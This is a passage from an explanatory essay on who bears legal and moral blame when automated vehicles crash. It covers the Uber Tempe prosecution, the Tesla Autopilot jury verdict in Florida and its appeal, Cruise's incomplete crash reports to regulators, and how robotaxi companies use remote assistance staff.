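This fits the view that a driver's blame depends on her decision to look away, regardless of what happened next, but the parties may not have had that view in mind. A plea agreement is a compromise, and a defendant who faces four to eight years in prison has a strong reason to accept probation even if she thinks a jury might acquit her.

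The plea also meant that no jury decided whether Vasquez had grossly deviated from the care expected of someone supervising an automated car. No appeals court considered whether automation complacency could excuse her, or whether her employer had left her with too little control. Garbarino accepted a plea about one person's conduct, which other courts do not have to treat as a ruling on safety drivers in general.

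### Could prosecutors have charged Uber?

Under Arizona law, a company can commit a crime in three main ways:

- It fails to perform a specific duty that the law imposes on it.
- Its directors or a senior manager commit, authorise or "recklessly tolerated" the criminal conduct.
- An employee commits the offence while acting for the company, and the offence is a misdemeanour or petty offence, or its statute expressly applies to companies.

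Arizona had imposed few specific legal duties on companies testing automated cars, so prosecutors would have had difficulty charging Uber with breaching one. The state did not require Uber to submit a safety plan, carry a second operator or leave the Volvo's braking system on. These permissive rules also made it easier for Uber to run a risky programme.

Prosecutors also could not simply hold Uber responsible for Vasquez's alleged offence, because negligent homicide is a felony and its definition does not expressly cover companies. There was a further dispute about whether she was acting for Uber. The company could say she was serving her own interests if she was watching television against its rules, but her conduct is much easier to attribute to Uber if she was reading its messages, as her lawyers claimed.

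The best way to prosecute Uber would have been through its senior managers. Prosecutors could have argued that the managers were criminally negligent when they assigned one person to each car and failed to check whether the operators were watching the road. The managers' distance from the crash would not have mattered if their criminal negligence had caused Herzberg's death.

There was evidence besides the programme manager's call to the police that managers had received warnings. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and company lawyers. According to Wired, he wrote that some car operators seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. He urged Uber to put a second operator back in each car and to shrink the fleet. His email became public in December 2018, three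 months before Polk cleared the company.

The phone violations that Uber had already caught were another warning. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators, told Wired that lone drivers were normally used only with more mature software. Senior managers who knew these facts and carried on may have been reckless. In Arizona, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, a more serious charge than negligent homicide.

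Uber would have had a substantial defence. It had trained Vasquez, banned phone use and dismissed some operators it caught using phones. It told Wired that cost was not a factor in removing the second operator, and had earlier told reporters that the second operator's job was to handle data, not safety. Executives could also claim that Miller's email came too close to the crash for them to act on it, though the phone violations had given them earlier warning.

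Prosecutors would also have had trouble proving causation. A jury might accept that a second operator would probably have kept Vasquez from looking down, but the standard was proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Volvo simulations were better evidence, because the factory braking avoided the collision in most of them. Uber could have replied that it had a technical reason for switching the system off and had employed a human to brake instead.

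If prosecutors had charged Uber with endangerment, they would not have had to prove that the company caused the death, but they would have had to show that senior managers were reckless. Uber could also have argued that its staffing policy created only a small risk on each trip, and that death became imminent only when Vasquez stopped watching the road.

A conviction would have been far from certain, but "no basis" seems too strong a description of the case against Uber, especially after the NTSB published its report. Investigating who received the warnings and what they did about them could have shown whether any senior manager was criminally negligent or reckless.

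The case against Vasquez was simpler than one against Uber would have been. Her job was to prevent crashes, and prosecutors had her streaming records and video of her looking down. To prosecute Uber, they would have had to identify the responsible managers and connect decisions made months earlier to one death. This probably made Vasquez easier to charge, but it does not show that she was more to blame.

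### What Uber faced instead

Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and her daughter, Christine Wood, who told Wired that the amount was in the low millions of dollars. Uber settled with Herzberg's parents and son months later, according to her mother. Kratter and Morrison suspect that the company settled quickly to keep damaging evidence out of a civil case. That may be one reason, but companies also settle to limit costs and bad publicity.

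Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing a week after the crash. In late May 2018, Uber laid off the nearly 300 people who worked on its self-driving cars in Tempe, including Vasquez. It never resumed testing in the state. These consequences were serious, but no court had found Uber guilty of anything, and many of the employees who lost their jobs had no say in its safety decisions.

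In response to Wood's negligence suit against Arizona, the state later alleged that Uber was "vicariously liable" for its employee, according to Wired. The court dismissed the suit. Arizona's claim was consistent with its prosecutors charging only Vasquez, because an employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong.

### Other prosecutions

Prosecutors have also charged people who were using driver assistance in their own time or for other work. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. According to Newsday, this is believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using a partially automated system.

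Riad pleaded no contest in 2023 and received two years of probation. As with Vasquez, no trial tested how far reliance on automation should reduce a driver's blame. Unlike Vasquez, he was not employed to test the system, and Tesla did not control his working conditions, so little can be learned from his case about how an employer's staffing or supervision affects a safety driver's responsibility.

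The operator of Toyota's e-Palette, an automated shuttle, had a job more like Vasquez's. In August 2021, the shuttle hit and injured a visually impaired athlete in the Paralympic village in Tokyo, and police opened an investigation. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said the shuttle had stopped at a junction and the operator was moving it manually with a joystick. If so, the main question was how the operator drove, not whether they had monitored the software properly.

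A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows why it is important to establish what the driver did before blaming either him or the software. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police he had been using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, the local news site Covering Katy reports.

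The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that the Tesla driver had engaged the system. But vehicle data indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going more than 70 miles an hour when it crashed. Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* reports that the criminal complaint describes searches on his phone about the software being too timid.

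If a court accepts this evidence, it would mean that the driver caused the car to accelerate, unlike someone who fails to notice a software error. The argument that a supervisor lacked control would then be much weaker. He has only been charged so far, and the NTSB's findings may change. Avila's family has also sued the driver for negligence and Tesla for defective design, so a civil court may have to consider both his conduct and the software.

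A company can face criminal charges after a crash. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, with submitting a false report to regulators, not over the way it had tested its cars. Prosecutors could prove that offence from what the company knew and wrote, without showing that a manager's decisions about staffing or software had caused anyone's injuries.

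## How do the public and juries divide blame between the overseer and the manufacturer?

No jury divided the blame for Elaine Herzberg's death between Rafaela Vasquez and Uber, because Herzberg's family settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty. But psychologists have asked members of the public to judge similar hypothetical crashes, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a real crash between Tesla and the driver of one of its cars.

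### Blame in invented crashes

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three online studies with 2,538 American participants. Most of the stories involved a car with a main driver and a second driver, who watched and was supposed to correct any mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A safety driver's job matches the case where a machine drives and a human watches.

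In one kind of story, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. In the other, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver took over and swerved into a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy it was and how far it had caused the death. The answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The first study produced these averages:

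| Arrangement | What went wrong | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human watches | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine watches | Neither avoids the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives, human watches | Human wrongly takes over | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives, machine watches | Machine wrongly takes over | 19 | 84 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. In the setup that matches a safety driver's job, the gap was 15.5 points, or roughly half a standard deviation, estimated from the published confidence intervals.

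The gap arises because people blame the machine less when a human is watching it, not because they blame the human more. When two machines shared a car and made the same mistakes, each scored about 68. A machine that was driving scored 11 points lower if a human was watching it. In the second study, the industry (the car or its manufacturer) scored 76 for a fully autonomous car and 60 for a car with a human watching. The human watcher in the first study scored about the same whether the main driver was a person or a machine.

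A company can therefore expect the public to blame its software less if it puts a person in the seat, even if that person fails to act. This fits Elish's claim that an operator protects the technology's reputation, although in these stories the blame did not shift from the machine to the operator. Awad and colleagues could not explain the reduction in blame. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the software do not account for it. The reduction also disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

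Some participants blamed people who could not have prevented the crash. The occupant of a fully autonomous car, who had no part in driving it, received a blame score of 33 when the car failed to avoid a pedestrian. Awad and colleagues suggest that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility by getting in. But the maker of an ordinary car scored 36 when a human driver made the same mistake, so participants may simply have been reluctant to give anyone a zero.

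In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues more directly studied drivers' ability to avoid a crash. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. That is probably unfair, but it could still be coherent, because a driver with less control than usual still has some control.

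People who might oversee an autonomous vehicle themselves can blame the overseer just as much. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, a survey published in November, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed. The ambulance would drive itself, and the crew would not have to steer or brake. For ordinary journeys, 21 of the 34 (62 percent) chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency journeys, 19 chose the crew, nine the system or its manufacturer, and six the fire department. Those who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85 percent of the responsibility.

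With only 34 respondents, the true share of similar staff who would choose the crew could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 76 percent, even if the sample were random. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also asked about "operational responsibility", which respondents may have understood as a professional duty rather than blame. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver might be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was in control.

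### What a juror knows that a participant does not

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve manufacturers when both the human and the machine had made mistakes. Lawsuits would then put too little pressure on companies to improve their cars, so the researchers suggested that federal regulation might have to provide that pressure instead.

Their experiments are weak evidence for that prediction. Participants did not learn how the company in the stories had tested its software, what its advertisements promised or whether it had ignored warnings. Jurors may hear weeks of evidence on these matters and see the witnesses cross-examined. A judge then instructs them on the law, and they have to reach a verdict together.

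Jurors also have to divide 100 percent of the fault, while participants could give both drivers 90 points. If we convert the ratings into shares anyway, a machine that drives while a human watches gets 44 percent of the blame in the first study and 46 percent in the second. A jury's percentage also determines how much money someone receives, which may influence the percentage jurors choose.

In the experiments, the machine scored 57 when it was driving and neither it nor the human avoided the pedestrian, but only 16 when the human had overridden it. A manufacturer's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to argue that the driver overrode the car, and the victim's lawyers to argue that both the driver and the car failed. Lawyers for the two sides did almost exactly that in the Florida case.

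### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which steered and controlled speed. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

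The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out the evidence before the trial, much of which counted against McGee. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 miles an hour that Autopilot allowed on that road. He admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked. At 62 miles an hour, the car takes 11 seconds to cover that distance. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly needs about 3.5 seconds of warning to stop. McGee also said he had understood that he, not the car, was responsible for detecting stop signs.

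Other evidence counted against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers use the function on two-lane county roads like this one. Although McGee knew he was responsible for driving, he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

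Tesla also had a record of McGee's behaviour. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", penalties for inattentive driving that interrupt the use of Autopilot. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. According to the plaintiffs, Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use of the system. This alleged inaction resembles Uber's failure to review the video of its drivers, except that Tesla's software had already identified the inattention.

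### What each side argued

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial, according to Midpage's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The jury therefore never decided whether Tesla's marketing was itself unlawful, but it did hear about that marketing. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers said the name Autopilot showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

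The plaintiffs said the design was defective because Tesla did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, judged drivers' attention by their hands on the wheel without using a camera to watch them, and designed the emergency braking only for objects in the car's lane or directly ahead.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted. This is a good answer on emergency braking, since one of those experts, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that the braking should have activated.

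Tesla's answer is weaker on the other two features. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a car with Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla could have used existing technology to restrict Autopilot to the roads that its manual recommended.

It is less clear that either feature would have prevented the crash. Without Autopilot, McGee could still have driven too fast, dropped his phone and reached for it. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, conceded before trial that saying he would not have been using his phone would be speculation. The plaintiffs replied that he had become complacent, and that a man who is steering for himself is less likely to take his eyes off the road for so long. The experiments on human monitoring make this plausible, though they cannot establish what one man would have done. Jurors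 in a civil case only have to find that the plaintiffs' account is more likely than not to be true.

### The verdict and the sum

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant, but jurors could still assign him a share of the blame.

They valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which was $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had requested in their closing argument. The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts the award to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million before the division of fault, and the rest was for Angulo. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own percentage, so the calculation is simple:

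| | Loss as valued by the jury | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67 percent came to $86.4 million. Tesla owed none of it, and the plaintiffs could collect from McGee only what he had agreed to pay in his settlement. Before the verdict, the plaintiffs had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, and Tesla had refused.

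The jury blamed the human twice as much as the manufacturer, which gives some support to Awad and colleagues. Jurors gave Tesla a smaller share than the 44 to 46 percent implied by the experiments, perhaps because McGee had done more wrong than the human in those stories, who only failed to intervene. But the punitive damages put far more pressure on the company than the researchers expected from a jury.

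Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they do not measure Tesla's share of the blame for the crash. The jurors may have been reacting partly to what happened afterwards. Cummings, who had testified for the plaintiffs, told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the award was a response to Tesla's "cover up" of data from the car, but she was guessing at the jurors' reasons. In its motion, Tesla objects that the judge had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and says the jury should not have heard about the matter.

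### The appeal

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several organisations filed briefs supporting the company in July.

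The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with three other trade associations, calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla added one safety technology and the jury then punished the company for not adding more. Some of the missing features also carry risks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability gives companies a reason to make better and safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

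Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends on what a company can do to avoid the next verdict. Tesla could have limited Autopilot to highways and kept selling it, though it would have lost some customers' goodwill. The Chamber's worry will be more serious if juries start to demand features that no carmaker has managed to build.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This treats blame as a fixed total, but a company that bears a third of the responsibility for a death may have behaved very badly or only slightly badly.

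Tesla has a better argument based on Florida law, which allows punitive damages against manufacturers only for conduct about as culpable as manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla says the evidence there was essentially the same and that federal judges must follow the state court's reading of state law.

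Even if the appeals court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Tesla says Florida caps them at three times the compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked for the same limit if the court does not throw out the judgment entirely. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, it is $387 million, well above the $200 million punitive award. If it is based only on Tesla's share, it is about $128 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

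In September, the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the judges to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

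### Trials that Tesla won

Two California juries had earlier sided with Tesla. Justine Hsu claimed that Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a kerb on a Los Angeles street in 2019. In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. In October 2023, a Riverside County jury found no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 that left a highway in 2019 and hit a tree. The crash killed the driver, Micah Lee, and seriously injured his two passengers. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on.

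The Florida plaintiffs had an advantage over Hsu because they were bystanders. She had chosen the car and switched on the system, while Benavides Leon and Angulo had only stopped by the road to look at the stars. The law adds to this advantage. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver who sued Tesla and received the same 67 percent share of the fault would recover nothing in most states, because those states bar claims by people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries. That rule does not block a claim by a bystander who has no share of the fault.

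Bystander status cannot explain everything, since Lee's passengers were not driving either. The Riverside jury considered a manufacturing defect, a fault in that particular car, and had real doubt about whether the software was involved. In Florida, nobody disputed that Autopilot was at least partly engaged, and the jury could criticise the design of every car that had it.

Three verdicts are too few to show how juries generally divide blame. They are also an unusual sample, because Tesla has often settled before trial. It may well settle the cases it most expects to lose, and if so, the verdicts make its position look stronger than it is.

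### What percentages allow

The Florida jury could conclude that McGee was careless and that Tesla was at fault for a system that encouraged carelessness. A jury in a criminal trial of the driver cannot reduce the conviction in proportion to the company's share of the blame. It can consider the company's conduct only where that conduct bears on the charge, for example because it made the driver's mistake a smaller departure from reasonable care. A judge may also consider it at sentencing, but that neither holds the company responsible nor compensates the victim.

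Comparative fault also gives both sides a reason to investigate. Each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee cost the plaintiffs $1.29 million in compensation, so they had a strong incentive to find out what Tesla knew, and Tesla had the same incentive to document every mistake McGee made. The prosecutors who charged Vasquez gained nothing by presenting evidence against Uber, and her lawyers complained that the grand jury had heard almost none.

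The percentages are rough. No formula converts 23 strikeouts and a missing road restriction into 33 percent, jurors do not have to explain their figure, and another jury might have chosen 20 or 45 percent. Judges accept this imprecision in dividing damages, but it would be much harder to accept in setting a prison sentence.

### Why an employed driver's case is different

If McGee had been a Tesla test driver who dropped his phone on a shift, Tesla would have been vicariously liable for his 67 percent share of the blame. It would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, so it would have gained little by persuading the jury that he was mostly responsible.

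The manufacturer's main defence in owner cases is therefore of little use to a company that employs safety drivers, unless it can show that the driver was not acting in the course of her work. The company has less reason to dispute her share of the blame and more reason to settle before a jury hears about its own decisions. That may be one reason Uber settled with part of Herzberg's family within ten days. Such settlements also mean that civil courts will rarely decide how much blame a safety driver deserves, though they are better equipped to do so than criminal courts.

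Some of the plaintiffs' arguments in Florida would not work for a safety driver either. Under one of Florida's tests, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An owner forms those expectations from the product's name, its advertisements and its manual, if he reads it. A safety driver is not a consumer, and her employer should have told her that the prototype makes mistakes and that she is there to catch them. She has less excuse than McGee for assuming that the car will stop, unless the company misinformed her. Vasquez's lawyers claimed something similar, that Uber had told its operators the Volvo's emergency braking was always on.

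An owner also makes choices that a company makes for a safety driver. McGee chose to use Autopilot on an unlit county road and to exceed the speed limit there. Uber chose the loop that Vasquez drove, scheduled her shift, and removed the colleague who would have been with her. A jury dividing fault between her and Uber would have had to assign those decisions to Uber, whereas Tesla could fairly assign many of the equivalent ones to its customer.

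## Who answers when nobody sits in the driver's seat?

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, and stopped with her underneath. Its software had not detected her there. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

A safety driver probably would not have prevented the first impact, because the woman landed in front of the car with little warning. Preventing the dragging would have been much easier than what Vasquez had to do in Tempe, because the car had already stopped and a safety driver who had just felt it run over someone would only have had to keep it there. If that driver had let it move off, prosecutors would have had an obvious person to charge. But the only human driver involved had fled, and Cruise had to answer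 for what its car did.

### What Cruise told regulators

The morning after the crash, Cruise employees held a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. They left the dragging out of their summary, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing.

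Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, records that the agency received it before Cruise filed its first written report. But neither that report nor the follow-up on 11 October mentioned the dragging, which Cruise first described in an update on 3 November.

State regulators learned even less at first. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides which robotaxi companies may carry passengers. In a declaration filed with the CPUC (2023), a commission employee said that a Cruise representative had phoned on 3 October to report that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The representative did not mention that the car then drove another 20 feet at 7 miles an hour with the woman beneath it. Dilgassa (2023), a CPUC analyst, said the video arrived on 19 October, and only because she had requested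 information.

Three penalties followed:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. The CPUC (2024) had earlier refused Cruise's request for mediation, which came with an offer of $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. For at least two years, Cruise also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations.
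- In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if the company breaks the agreement.

### Punished for the crash or for the report?

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told regulators. Cruise would have owed none of it if its first reports had described the dragging. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) required the company to answer for incomplete information and misleading public comments, not for how its car drove. SFist (2024) reports that the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation of the crash.

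The crash itself hurt Cruise more than the penalties did. The California DMV suspended its permits, and Newsday reports that state regulators considered its cars a danger to public safety. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Its permit to carry passengers was still suspended after the CPUC fine, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. SFist puts Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million, nearly four times the three penalties combined.

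None of these measures required anyone to find that Cruise was to blame. A regulator can suspend a permit to protect the public, a recall fixes a fault, and a company can settle a claim without admitting anything. Blame depends mostly on whether Cruise's engineers or managers should have foreseen that a car might pull over with a person trapped beneath it. None of the three penalty cases resolved that question, although NHTSA kept a separate investigation of the software open.

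Like the earlier decision not to charge Uber, the prosecution of Cruise was therefore not a judgment on the company's engineering. Employees did face consequences over the reports, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for making sure that those it identified as responsible no longer worked there.

Elish's moral crumple zone applies when a human operator is near the accident, and Cruise had none in the car. Regulators focused on the company within weeks, whereas in Tempe the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The lack of an operator may partly explain the difference. But Cruise's incomplete reports gave regulators another reason to pursue it, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the lack of an operator mattered.

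### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says the service began with about a dozen cars accompanied by "safety monitors". The monitors sit in the passenger seat, according to Wired's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

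A monitor can see the road as well as a safety driver can, and she can ask a remote operator for help. But the Model Y's pedals are in front of the driver's seat, so she can't keep a foot above the brake as Uber taught its operators to do. Reaching across for the wheel would be slow and awkward. Even a stop button would only let her stop the car, which is not always the safest response.

Sitting outside the driver's seat limits what a safety monitor can fairly be blamed for. A monitor who fell asleep would still be neglecting her job, but investigators would have to show that she could have prevented the crash from where she sat. Tesla chose that seat, and the company may also benefit from her presence if the public reacts like the participants in Awad's experiments, who blamed a machine less when a human was watching it.

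Tesla reported 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, and Electrek found that a monitor was aboard in every one. Most were rear-endings and sideswipes by other drivers, so the total is weak evidence that the monitors performed poorly. In March 2026, for example, a car ran into the back of a Tesla that was waiting to turn left. EVwire, which reproduced Tesla's accounts of the crashes, calculates an average speed of 5.9 miles an hour and notes that nobody was seriously hurt.

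A monitor had more opportunity to help in September 2025, when a Tesla turned into a parking lot at 6 miles an hour and hit a metal chain across the entrance. But she would still have had to see the thin chain, realise the software had missed it and stop the car from the passenger seat. A Tesla hit another chain in Dallas the following May, which suggests the software had a recurring problem with chains.

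Tesla began running a few cars in Austin without safety monitors in January 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a vendor's blog post. By May the service had spread to Dallas and Houston, but it had fewer than 100 cars, and Wired reported that fewer than half appeared to run without a monitor. In July, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) noted that Tesla had not yet used faster routes without a supervisor in the car. As monitors leave the cars, the remaining human oversight comes from people working remotely.

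### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Their replies describe the job in some detail, though each company was describing its own practice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the work at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises human truckers. Waymo's reply gives the fullest account of the process:

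1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a request for advice. It remains in control while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent with a certificate for that type of task.
3. The agent studies the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the advice with current conditions and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
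5. The agent returns to a general pool, and her next request comes from another vehicle.

The exchange usually takes seconds. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. Waymo does not expect its agents to supervise 43 cars at once, which nobody could do.

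Remote assistance avoids much of the difficulty that Mackworth found in his experiments, because an agent looks when the software requests help and doesn't have to watch for a rare event. But she arrives in the middle of a situation she hasn't been following, and she can help only if the software detects that it needs advice. Uber's software raised no alarm in Tempe until it was too late, so a remote assistant could not have helped, and it would make no sense to blame one for such a crash.

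Waymo says its agents are not there to prevent collisions in real time. But they can help afterwards. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. In San Francisco, Cruise's car moved to the side without detecting that a woman was under it.

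Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before requesting help, and send a remote agent a plan to approve or change. Tesla goes much further than the others by letting its operators take over the driving as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

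### What the companies told Markey, and what they withheld

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) opened the inquiry on 3 February with letters to the companies, and on 31 March it published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies differ in where their staff work and in how long a signal takes to travel between car and human:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way signal delay |
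|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

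About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office objects that a Philippine licence is no substitute for passing an American test. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The other companies require American licences, although Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one.

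Markey's office is also worried about signal delays, citing research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 miles an hour travels about 4.4 feet in that time. This is a good reason to want Tesla's delay figures, since its operators sometimes drive remotely. Delay matters much less for an agent who answers a question, since she takes seconds to read the scene and the software is supposed to check her answer before acting on it.

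Working conditions also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. If an Aurora specialist gave bad advice in the eleventh hour of a shift, the company would have to explain the shift's length as well as the mistake.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves most of them itself. That may be true, but without the number, outsiders can't tell whether an agent handles five requests an hour or 50, so they can't judge whether a hurried mistake was the agent's fault or the result of understaffing.

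Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Zoox referred him to its public crash reports. Tesla's remote operators had driven two cars into obstacles by 26 March, but in its reply of that date the company did not answer the question and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets.

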